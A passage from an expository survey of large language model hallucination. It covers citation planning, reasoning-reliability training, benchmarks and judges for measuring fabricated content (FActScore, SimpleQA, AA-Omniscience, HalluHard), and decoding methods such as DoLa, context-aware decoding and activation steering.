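A question can also connect a sentence to the passage that answers it. In *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations*, Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues (2024) trained LongT5 to answer queries from ten passages and to cite a passage after each sentence. The model first lists the questions it will answer, roughly one per sentence, and answers them only in the text.

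They compared two ways of getting the questions. Either the planner writes them, or another model first attaches up to five questions to each passage and the planner selects which to copy. Copying prevents the planner from adding questions that don't come from any passage, and it shows which passage each question came from. It also takes more computation, because questions must be generated for every passage.

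The automatic score in the table is the percentage of cited sentences that follow from the passages they cite, according to a classifier. For the human score, people read the output for 50 queries and marked each sentence as fully supported, partly supported, unsupported or contradicted.

| Plan | Supported, automatic | Fully supported, human |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.64% | 46.91% |
| Questions written by the model | 74.16% | 49.41% |
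| Questions copied from the passages | 74.35% | 58.28% |
| Written by the model, unanswerable ones deleted | 81.25% | – |

Planning raises the automatic score by less than two points. Human readers saw a larger difference, and the system with copied questions had a significant lead over both others. The readers were also much stricter than the classifier, and judged 37% of sentences unsupported even with the best plan. The automatic figures therefore overstate how far a reader can rely on the citations.

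Removing the questions that the passages could not answer raised the automatic score of the self-written plans by 7.09 points, more than four times what the plans had added by themselves. The overlap with the reference answers hardly changed. As with FROST, most of the measured benefit came from checking the plan against the source and revising it.

Fierro and colleagues also tested the model that writes its own questions on datasets it had not trained on. Human readers judged 88% of its cited sentences fully supported, compared with 77% for a 2023 version of ChatGPT. But its answers contained less of the expected information, with an average correctness score of 17.3 against ChatGPT's 24.4.

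*Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) describes a plan made of quotations from the source. The system selects relevant passages, groups those that belong in the same sentence and writes one sentence from each group. The plan therefore cannot contain an invented name, but the model may still combine the quotations wrongly when it writes a sentence.

Narayan and colleagues name FROST as the work closest to their blueprints, and Fierro and colleagues modeled their own work on the blueprints. FROST's developers cite Yao and colleagues' story planner and a 2018 story system by Lara Martin and colleagues. Fierro and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Angela Fan, but it is the one that introduced ELI5, a question-answering dataset, not her paper on story planning.

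### Outlines for longer texts

Planning before writing is now common in systems for long documents. In *RH-RAG* (2026), a planning program reads summaries of the available documents, drafts an outline and attaches a search query to each section. When the writing program reaches a section, it uses the query to fetch the evidence. Planning searches instead of claims suits a long report, for which a complete list of claims would be unwieldy, but it means that nobody can check the claims at the planning stage.

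*A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (2026) traces the outline-first approach to Yao and colleagues' story planner and notes that researchers usually evaluate the finished text rather than the outline. This makes it hard to tell whether an error began in the plan or in the wording.

Stronger models have not eliminated the problem. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five large models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Blinded raters scored the human summaries higher for faithfulness and information, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale, though some of the models scored higher for coherence. Prompting the models to reason before writing, or to correct their own drafts, did not remove the human advantage. Unlike FROST and the blueprint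 systems, these prompts did not add a separate check against the source to decide what stayed in a plan.

### Exploring a claim without committing to it

When a chatbot answers from memory, there is no source to check a plan against. But many current models write long reasoning before they answer, which can serve as a rough plan. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that such models usually carry everything from the reasoning into the answer, including guesses. They trained models to label each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable and to base the answer on the reliable ones. The model can still explore doubtful ideas in its reasoning, but it should not commit to them in the answer.

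They prepared the training examples in three steps:

1. A model answers a question and writes out its reasoning.
2. A checking program splits each reasoning step into atomic claims, short statements of one fact each, and looks for evidence with a search engine. If the share of supported claims reaches a threshold, the step counts as reliable.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that it depends only on reliable steps and adds nothing new.

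In a sample of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised the share of supported claims from 68% to 80%. The model then trains on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answers by ordinary maximum likelihood. Smaller models also receive a second round of training, in which a larger model corrects their token probabilities on text they have generated. The trained model does not need a search engine in use, because it generates the labels along with the reasoning.

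The threshold follows from weighing the two possible mistakes. Suppose that including a correct step is worth u₁, including a wrong one costs u₂ and leaving a step out is worth nothing. If the step is correct with probability p, including it has an expected value of

u₁p − u₂(1 − p)

This is zero or more when p is at least u₂ / (u₁ + u₂). If a false statement does three times as much harm as a true one does good, the model should include only steps that are at least 75% likely to be right. Luo and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and kept the one that worked best, rather than setting u₁ and u₂ by hand. Low thresholds let in more errors, and high ones excluded useful information.

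On five sets of questions, they scored the answers with VeriScore, which combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims. The average score rose from 61.5 to 71.8 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.5 to 73.1 for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the first round of training raised the share of supported claims from 60% to 71%, while the score for the amount of useful content fell from 79 to 73. With the complete method, the Qwen models' answers were 56% to 63% shorter.

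Two experiments suggest that the labels control the answer. When Luo and colleagues switched labels from unreliable to reliable, the answers grew longer, and the opposite switch shortened them. When they trained Qwen3-14B with the labels but kept the original answers, its average score was 68.0, hardly above the 67.5 it had without any of this training, so labelling doubtful steps is of little use if the model has not learned to leave them out.

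The method is limited because a model cannot reliably label what it has no knowledge of. On questions about people's lives, the first round of training raised Qwen3-8B's share of supported claims from 31% to only 46%. Giving the untrained model documents to write from raised its VeriScore on these questions from 40 to 84, while the first round of training without documents raised it only to 50. The size of the gains is also somewhat uncertain because VeriScore supplied both the reliability scores for training and the test results. A model may have learned to score well in cases where VeriScore is wrong.

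## How fabricated content is measured

The results for plans depended partly on the checker, since human readers accepted far fewer cited sentences than a classifier did. Researchers measure hallucination in three main ways. They test whether a source document supports a summary, check a long answer claim by claim, or mark short answers against a key. All three can produce a "hallucination rate", but each rate is a percentage of a different total, so a model with a 20% rate on one test may be worse than a model with a 40% rate on another.

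### Testing whether the source supports a summary

The usual automatic test for summaries is based on entailment. A source entails a sentence if a reader who accepts the source would also accept the sentence. The test runs in four steps:

1. A program splits the summary into sentences.
2. If the source is too long for the classifier, the program cuts it into passages.
3. The classifier, trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled, estimates for each passage and sentence how likely it is that the passage entails the sentence, contradicts it or does neither.
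4. The program keeps the highest entailment probability for each sentence, then averages these or counts the sentences above a threshold.

If the classifier gives the three summaries of the Ebola vaccine article entailment probabilities of 0.96 (approved in 2019), 0.03 (approved in 2014) and 0.08 (trials in China), only the 2019 summary passes a threshold of 0.5. The summary about China fails even though it is true, because entailment measures faithfulness to the article, not factuality.

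In their XSum study, Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores matched human judgments of faithfulness better than ROUGE did. These scores don't measure whether a summary is useful, so a program that copies one sentence from the article always passes, even if the sentence is irrelevant.

The classifier can also be wrong. Vectara, a company that sells document search, has ranked language models since 2023 with its own detector, HHEM. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains that the company built a second detector, FaithJudge, because current ones had too many limitations. ("RAG" is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model writes from documents that a search has fetched.) FaithJudge uses a large language model as the judge and gives it examples of hallucinations that people have annotated. Vectara reports that this substantially improves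 detection. Its new leaderboard covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries.

### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A sentence can be mostly right and still contain an error. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore splits a text into atomic claims and reports the share that a reference source supports. Min and colleagues applied it to biographies, with Wikipedia as the reference. Suppose a model writes: "Abraham Verghese, a physician and novelist, won the Man Booker Prize for *Cutting for Stone*, published in 2009." This yields five claims:

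- Verghese is a physician.
- Verghese is a novelist.
- Verghese wrote *Cutting for Stone*.
- *Cutting for Stone* appeared in 2009.
- *Cutting for Stone* won the Man Booker Prize.

If four of the five claims in a sentence are true, the sentence scores 80%, whereas an entailment test would fail the whole sentence. A model's overall score is its average over the questions it answered. ChatGPT scored 58% in 2023. Some of the remaining 42% may have been true, because a correct detail counts as unsupported if Wikipedia omits it.

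In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind replaced Wikipedia with web search. They wrote LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long answers on 38 topics, and a checking program called SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. *HalluHard* (Dongyang Fan, not Angela Fan of the story planner, with Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes how SAFE works. A language model first extracts claims that make sense on their own, so that "it won the prize" becomes a statement about a named book. For each claim, the model runs five searches, basing each new query on the results so far, and then decides whether the results support the claim.

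SAFE receives only the short snippets that Google shows under each link. If the evidence is in a table or a footnote, SAFE may reject a true claim, and a vaguely worded snippet may lead it to accept a false one. Dongyang Fan and colleagues found this a particular problem with specialised and technical claims.

The share of claims that are supported is called precision. With S supported and N unsupported claims,

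precision = S / (S + N)

Precision alone rewards short answers. A model that writes a single safe sentence about Verghese can score 100%, while one that gives 40 correct facts and 10 wrong ones scores 80%. The DeepMind researchers added a measure of quantity, recall, which rises until the answer contains a chosen number K of supported claims. They combined the two as F1@K:

recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

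F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With K set to 50, the single sentence has a recall of 0.02 and an F1@K of 0.04. The longer answer has precision and recall of 0.8, so its F1@K is also 0.8.

However, this correction can reward an answer for adding claims that lower its precision. When S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (S + N + K). If the longer answer gains ten more claims, five of them false, its precision drops to 0.75 but its F1@K rises to 0.82. At a score of 0.8, adding any claim that is more than 40% likely to be right raises the expected score. F1@K is therefore better suited to users who want a full answer than to those who will act on every sentence.

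LongFact has also become easy. Its topics are well documented online, and according to Dongyang Fan and colleagues, GPT-5 models can reach an error rate of about 1% on it without searching the web.

### Right, wrong or abstained

Short factual questions avoid the problem of splitting a text into claims. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of questions with one undisputed answer. A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Suppose a model takes 100 questions, gets 50 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its error rate can be any of the following:

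- 20 / 100 = 20% of all questions
- 20 / 70 = 28.6% of the questions it attempted
- 20 / 50 = 40% of the questions it did not answer correctly

SimpleQA reports the share of all questions answered incorrectly (20% here) and the share of attempts that are correct (71.4%, the complement of 28.6%). AA-Omniscience, a larger test by the company Artificial Analysis, uses the 40% figure as its hallucination rate. FActScore is closest to the 28.6% figure because it excludes questions a model declines.

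The table uses four imaginary models to show how much the rates can differ. AA-Omniscience also has a net score, shown in the last column, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

| Right / wrong / abstained | Errors, all questions | Errors, attempts | Errors, questions not answered correctly | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 20 / 30 | 20% | 28.6% | 40% | 30 |
| 55 / 45 / 0 | 45% | 45% | 100% | 10 |
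| 95 / 5 / 0 | 5% | 5% | 100% | 90 |
| 10 / 4 / 86 | 4% | 28.6% | 4.4% | 6 |

The second row shows the first row's model guessing on the 30 questions where it had abstained. It gets five right, which raises its accuracy from 50% to 55%, so a test that counts only right answers rewards guessing. The model in the third row answers almost every question correctly, but AA-Omniscience would give it a hallucination rate of 100% because it never abstains. The rate is only 4.4% for the model in the last row, which answers very few questions correctly. This rate measures what a model does when it lacks the answer, so it needs to be read alongside accuracy.

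*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, covering 42 topics including law, health, business and software engineering. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, and Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates.

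Scores have risen a lot since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which replaced the original version in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first at its "Max" setting, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The new version dropped questions that too many models could answer, and most models score lower on it than on the original, so the questions did not get easier.

The gap between 79 and 67 implies that Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it failed to answer correctly, so the model that leads on knowledge still usually gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. The name LFM3-1.7B suggests that the model has only 1.7 billion parameters, and a model that small is more likely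 to have a low rate because it abstains often than because it knows a lot.

If a public test leaks into training data, models may repeat memorised answers. Artificial Analysis checked for this by comparing models' net scores on public questions with their net scores on questions it keeps private. Across 86 models, the two scores differed by an average of 0.2 points and had a correlation of 0.991, so there is little sign of memorised answers.

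### HalluHard and conversations with citations

Web search makes short questions much easier, and GPT-5-thinking with search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly. Dongyang Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to stay difficult for models with search and to be closer to how people use chatbots. It starts from 950 questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. In one legal question, a mechanic is on trial for assault, and the model must decide whether a court may hear a witness who says the mechanic had planned to be a thousand miles away.

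Each conversation has three turns. The tested model answers an opening question and then two natural follow-ups, each of which a second model generates from the conversation so far. The tested model is given the whole conversation each time it answers. Every question outside programming includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

A judging program then extracts the claims and searches for the cited sources in up to five rounds. Unlike SAFE, it can open whole web pages and PDFs, and it stops searching when it has enough evidence. It checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. One claim in the study cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but described its questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

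HalluHard mainly measures faithfulness to a cited source. A true statement with a made-up reference counts as a hallucination, so a rate of 60% does not mean 60% of what a model wrote was false. This distinction matters most for models without search, which have to recall references from memory.

Code rarely comes with citations, so the judge instead checks for packages, functions and arguments that do not exist. One example is importing a "dataframe" from NumPy, a mathematics library that has no such component. A single such error fails the whole response. The averages below combine the share of failed code responses with the share of failed claims in the other three fields.

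| Model (February 2026) | Average | Coding | Legal | Medical | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 50.3% | 52.8% | 92.8% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 31.7% | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
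| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% |

Claude Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average hallucination rate of the 17 configurations in the study, and GPT-5.2-thinking had the lowest without search. The best model with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-Chat, averaged 75.8%. These results date from February 2026 and do not include Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so they reflect how hard the test was for models available then rather than what current models can do.

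Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5, but the rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases and for Opus on code. On research questions, search reduced faulty references from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Even with search, the cited source did not support 29.5% of claims for Opus and 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

Dongyang Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to file formats. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from a link, so they cited work they had not read in full. GPT-5.2-thinking cited research papers more often, while Opus relied more on encyclopedias. Some of Opus's lead may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to access rather than from describing them more carefully.

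In the fields that require citations, error rates rose in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation, because the model conditions each answer on its earlier ones. In programming, the rates fell as conversations that began with a request to build something narrowed to fixing a single function. A test with only one question per conversation can't detect either effect.

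To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each field other than programming and drew five claims at random from every answer. This sampling stops long answers from dominating the average. The researchers argue that it also removes the advantage of short answers, since each answer contributes about the same number of claims. But a model can still lower its rate by making fewer and safer claims, because a random sample estimates the same precision as a full count.

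They also ran a separate test of 350 short questions, some about invented things, such as paintings and papers, and some about obscure real ones. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and answer wrongly on the obscure ones, perhaps because they had seen enough about an obscure painting in training to make a guess but not enough to get it right. A benchmark of only invented names would therefore make a model look more cautious than it is.

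### Errors by judges, annotators and answer keys

Most of these measures use one language model to grade another's output. To test their judge, Dongyang Fan and colleagues compared automatic judges with labels agreed on by two postgraduate students. The students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions.

| Comparison | Agreement on the reference | Agreement on whether it supports the claim |
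|---|---|---|
| The two students | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge does best on the harder question, whether a source supports a claim. However, its three-point lead over the OpenAI model amounts to about four claims, too few to show that it is better. Its main advantage over that model is that it costs about a third as much. The sample also comes from one field, so the judge's accuracy on legal and medical claims could differ.

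A judge's mistakes distort low hallucination rates more than high ones. Suppose a judge misjudges 12% of supported claims and 12% of unsupported ones. If 30% of a model's claims are unsupported, the judge will report 0.30 × 0.88 + 0.70 × 0.12, or about 35%. If only 5% are unsupported, it will report about 16%, and nearly three quarters of the claims it flags will be supported. So as models improve, a larger part of their measured hallucination rate comes from the judge's mistakes.

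Automatic judges can do better when the truth is already known. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life, so he could recognise every error himself. The best judges reached an F1 score of 0.93 at finding the hallucinations he had identified (1 would mean that they found all of them and flagged nothing else), although this result covers only one person's biography.

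Human labels are not a perfect standard either. The two students disagreed on about one claim in 13 even after reading the papers. In the DeepMind researchers' comparison, SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72% of claims. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. Low agreement with human annotators can therefore result from the annotators' mistakes, and checking for this requires a third, more careful reading.

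Answer keys also contain errors. SimpleQA's developers estimated that about 3% of its questions are faulty. This hardly matters for a model that gets half the questions wrong, but GPT-5-thinking with search misses only 4.9%, and faulty questions could account for more than half of those misses. Dongyang Fan and colleagues therefore consider SimpleQA largely saturated for models with search. Google researchers released a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, SimpleQA Verified, in 2025.

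Answer keys also go out of date. If a key names the holder of an office or a record and the holder later changes, a model that gives the new name is marked wrong. SimpleQA avoids most such cases by including only questions whose answers should not change, so it cannot test whether a model presents old information as current. Checkers that search the web use up-to-date evidence, but that evidence changes, so the same answer may pass one month and fail the next.

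### Which wrong answers count

Kim and colleagues argue that many studies mix up errors that have little in common. They examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating a model's uncertainty. Another 15% concluded that models needed outside knowledge, but most of these had not tested whether rewording the question was enough.

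Their alternative is to ask a model the same question in many ways, with different wordings, instructions and decoding settings, none of which adds a hint. If the original answer is wrong, the question falls into one of three groups:

- It is a *semantic illusion* if any version gets the right answer. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two" although they know that it was Noah.
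- It is *expressed uncertainty* if no version gets the right answer but at least one makes the model say that it is unsure.
- It is a *confabulation* if every version gets a confident wrong answer.

This scheme counts only semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations. It treats doubt differently from SimpleQA, whose grading instructions count a wrong answer as incorrect even if the model hedges it.

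Kim and colleagues tried the scheme on two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with questions from SimpleQA and the quiz collection TriviaQA. When all the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Adding one instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know" reduced confabulations to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty to 32%, while the share of semantic illusions hardly changed. One added instruction can therefore move about a third of a model's errors out of the hallucination count.

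They then re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The seven detectors that rely on uncertainty gave their highest average scores to expressed uncertainty, which is not hallucination under this definition. With the "I don't know" instruction included, the detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations. The same seven methods led to a right answer for about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but for 4% or fewer of the confabulations. Methods that used outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations.

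The difference in corrections is large and appeared with both models. The finding about detectors is weaker. When the instructions asked only for an answer, the detectors' average scores were 0.61 for expressed uncertainty and 0.54 for confabulations, a gap much smaller than the variation among methods. The labels also apply to questions rather than single replies, so if a model answers the original question confidently and wrongly but admits doubt in one of the other versions, Kim and colleagues file the question under expressed uncertainty. The detectors were given only the original question, so some of the replies counted as wrongly flagged may have been confident errors.

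The line between semantic illusions and confabulations is also uncertain. For a typical semantic illusion, only 13% to 17% of the rewordings produced the right answer, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. Testing more rewordings can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues treat the number of confabulations as an upper limit. They found that the labels become fairly stable after about ten rewordings, which is few enough to add the scheme to an ordinary test of short questions.

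## Changing how a trained model picks its words

A developer can also try to reduce hallucination by changing how a trained model chooses the next token, without changing its parameters or checking a plan. Some methods make the choice less random, some compare two sets of predictions, and activation steering alters the intermediate values the network computes.

### Random choice and true sentences

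Fan and colleagues introduced top-k sampling in their 2018 work on the WritingPrompts stories, drawing each word from the ten most probable. Beam search had produced short, generic sentences and stock phrases from the training stories, and unrestricted sampling had let in very unlikely words. Several of the ten words may fit in a story, but at most one is right when the next word is the year of an event.

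Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues (2019), in *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text*, measured what random choice does to accuracy. They gave a 1.4-billion-parameter model the title and first sentence of popular Wikipedia pages and checked the first five sentences of each continuation against Wikipedia. For 200 of the pages, people did the checking:

| Decoding rule | Repetitions | Supported | Supported, repeats removed | Distinct sentences: supported, out of those supported or refuted |
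|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 16.0% | 27.2% | 20.1% | 41% |
| Greedy | 35.6% | 32.5% | 17.6% | 42% |
| Beam search | 38.7% | 44.6% | 20.1% | 65% |
| Delayed beam search | 25.0% | 35.4% | 23.3% | 51% |

Beam search has a high share of supported sentences because it repeats itself. Without the repeats, it produced no more true sentences than top-k but fewer false ones, as the last column shows. Top-k was already limited to two tokens at each step, and larger values of k made accuracy worse. One top-k continuation called Princess Margaret the only surviving royal born in the same year as the Queen Mother, although the opening sentence gave 2002 as the year of her death.

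Massarelli and colleagues proposed a compromise, delayed beam search, which draws the first token of each sentence at random and completes the sentence by beam search. It produced the largest number of distinct supported sentences and was less repetitive than beam search.

### Less randomness as a sentence goes on

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, also vary the randomness within a sentence. They give the example "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister", which their model made up. The words "Samuel Witwer's father is" can still lead to a true sentence, and the error comes with the words after them. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore lowers the threshold of nucleus sampling with every token:

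p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, p the starting threshold, λ the rate of decay and ω a floor. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the threshold is 0.9 at the first token and 0.59 at the fifth. It reaches the floor at the twelfth token and returns to 0.9 when a new sentence begins.

In the Ebola vaccine example, the year is the eighth word, after "The first Ebola vaccine won approval in". If every word is one token, the threshold there is 0.43. Only "2019" (40%) and "2014" (25%) remain, and the chance of a wrong year falls from 56% under ordinary nucleus sampling to 38%. But the threshold depends on a word's position, not on whether the word states a fact. If the sentence began "In 2019", the year would be the second token and the threshold would be 0.81. With the same probabilities, the model could then pick any of the four years.

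Lee and colleagues tested the parts of the method on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Entity error is the share of names in the output that do not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. Variety is based on the number of different four-word sequences across ten continuations of the same prompt.

| Decoding | Entity error | Variety | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
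| With decay | 41.1% | 0.43 | 30.7% |
| With decay and reset | 41.5% | 0.52 | 10.3% |
| With decay, reset and floor | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |

The complete method keeps most of greedy decoding's accuracy and produces far more varied text, but it loses more than a third of the variety of ordinary nucleus sampling. Lowering p for the whole text leaves more errors at the same level of variety.

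Using a larger model helped more than changing the decoding rule. With 530 billion parameters, the entity error was 33.3% under ordinary nucleus sampling and 20.9% under greedy decoding. The errors that remain under greedy decoding cannot come from random choice. For instance, the large model attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman, who writes similar books, instead of Nicholas Sparks. In such cases the wrong name is the most probable one, so a method has to change the probabilities.

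### Comparing late layers with early ones

A Transformer computes its prediction in a stack of layers, 32 of them in Meta's LLaMA-7B, and normally only the output of the last layer becomes token probabilities. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, apply the same conversion to earlier layers to see how the prediction develops. In their example, where the right answer is "Olympia", the capital of Washington State, the wrong answer "Seattle" has a similar probability in all layers, while "Olympia" gains probability in the later ones. They took this as a sign that later layers add factual knowledge, and scored each token by its gain:

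score(x) = log q_late(x) − log q_early(x)

Suppose an early layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 45% and "Olympia" 5%, and the last layer gives them 50% and 40%. Greedy decoding picks "Seattle". DoLa picks "Olympia" because its probability grew eightfold between the two layers, while that of "Seattle" grew by only a ninth.

Used alone, the score would also favour nonsense, because a token whose probability rises from 0.001% to 0.1% shows a hundredfold increase. DoLa therefore excludes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability in the last layer, here 5%. For each new token, it also chooses the early layer whose predictions differ most from the last layer's. Predictions for names and dates tend to change until the final layers, whereas those for words such as "was" and "the" settle by the middle layers.

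The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as how long to wait before reporting a missing person. Its usual score is the percentage of answers that are both true and informative, because scoring truth alone would reward evasive answers such as "I have no comment". DoLa raised this score by 12 to 17 points on four sizes of LLaMA, for instance from 26.9% to 40.8% on the smallest. It slowed generation by at most 8%.

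On the model with 33 billion parameters, though, DoLa's gain came from answering more questions. The combined score rose from 31.7% to 49.1%, while the share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. The share of "I have no comment" answers fell from 38% to 8%. When asked about the effects of red shoes, for example, the model declined to comment without DoLa, but with DoLa it answered that they make it harder to hide.

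### Comparing predictions with and without the source

Context-aware decoding applies a similar contrast to faithfulness. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave LLaMA a text saying that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many times Argentina had won, the model still answered "Two", partly because its training data predated the third win. The method runs the model twice for every token, with and without the document, and favours tokens that the document makes more probable:

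adjusted probability ∝ p_with × (p_with / p_without)^α

At α = 0 this is ordinary decoding. If α = 1, and the model gives "Two" a probability of 80% without the document and 50% with it, and "Three" 10% without it and 40% with it, then "Two" scores 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.31 and "Three" scores 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 1.6, so the model favors "Three".

Shi and colleagues, who include Mike Lewis of the story planner, tested this on documents in which the right answer had been replaced with a random name, which a faithful model should then give as its answer. LLaMA-30B did so for 9.6% of questions with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with context-aware decoding. On XSum, an automatic score for factual consistency rose for all eight models tested, from 47.7 to 66.4 for LLaMA-30B. One article reported the death of an actor called Lally. Ordinary decoding produced the name "Pat Lally" and an age of 82, neither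 of which came from the article, and context-aware decoding left both out.

The gains were smaller for FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions. Its larger version rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on the swapped documents but fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the originals. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's training on those questions.

### Adding a direction to the internal state

Activation steering acts earlier, before the model has computed any token probabilities. While a network processes a text, each part of it outputs a list of numbers, called its activations. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to some of them. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used this to make answers more truthful. They worked on the attention heads:

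1. They ran the model on TruthfulQA questions paired with true and false answers and recorded the output of every head at the last token.
2. For each head, they trained a simple classifier to separate true answers from false ones. The best was right for 83% of the pairs held back for testing.
3. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate classifiers. For each, they computed the direction from the average activations for false answers to the average for true ones.
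4. During generation, they moved the output of these heads along that direction at every token.

If h is a head's output, θ the direction and σ the usual spread of activations along it, the new output is

h′ = h + α × σ × θ

where α sets the strength. Because the added term never changes, a developer can build it into the model permanently at almost no cost in speed.

The classifiers did about 40 points better than the model's own answers, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network holds information about truth that its answers do not reflect. The gap is partly inflated because a classifier that chooses between "true" and "false" is right half the time by guessing. Comparing directions gives better evidence. On LLaMA-7B, a random direction raised the share of true and informative answers from 30.5% to 31.2%, while the direction from false to true answers raised it to 42.3%. On Alpaca,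 a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%.

Stronger steering produces more true answers but also more replies of "I have no comment". On the chatbot Vicuna, the share of true answers rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of informative answers, inferred from the scores, fell from about 93% to 84%. Steering helped less on other questions. LLaMA-7B gained 4.7 and 1.5 points on multiple-choice versions of two general-knowledge sets. On TruthfulQA, putting example questions and answers in the prompt scored 49.5%, steering scored 43.5%, and doing both scored 51.4%.

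### Results on newer models

Researchers have since produced many variants. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviews 116 works, 48 of them on internal states, and questions what these internal signals measure. A token may gain probability from layer to layer because the model is integrating a fact, following an instruction or growing more confident in a mistake. Relying more on a document makes an answer more accurate only if the document is right. Huang also wants studies to count repairs and new errors separately. A method that corrects 10 answers and spoils 2 has the same net gain as one that corrects 40 and spoils 32, but users would see many more new errors from the second.

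The review contains no new experiments. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, reran the older methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already gives true and informative answers to 61% of TruthfulQA with greedy decoding. None of them helped:

| Method | Questions | Change from greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 200 | −1.0 points |
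| Inference-time intervention, best setting | 100 | −2.0 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.3 | 817 | +1.0 |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 200 | +12.0 |

With so few questions, a change of one or two points could be chance, so the results do not show that DoLa or steering does harm. But they make gains as large as those in 2023 unlikely on this model. Sun had to rewrite DoLa because the official code does not run on Llama 3, and a flaw in the new version could have hidden some benefit.

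The scores also depend on which language model grades the answers. The greedy score was 61% under the original judge but 39% when GPT-6 Astra graded the same texts. Having the model criticise and revise its answers raised the score by 3.1 points under the original judge and lowered it by 3.9 under GPT-6 Astra. The 12-point gain from step-by-step answers was scored only with the original judge, because those answers no longer existed and could not be regraded.

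Whether DoLa appears to help on TruthfulQA also depends on which score is used. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a multiple-choice test on Llama-3.2-3B in which the best answer ranked first on 54% of questions with DoLa, up from 18% without it. But DoLa lowered a second score, which takes all the true and false answers into account, from 74 to 42. In 2023, DoLa had raised both scores on LLaMA-7B.

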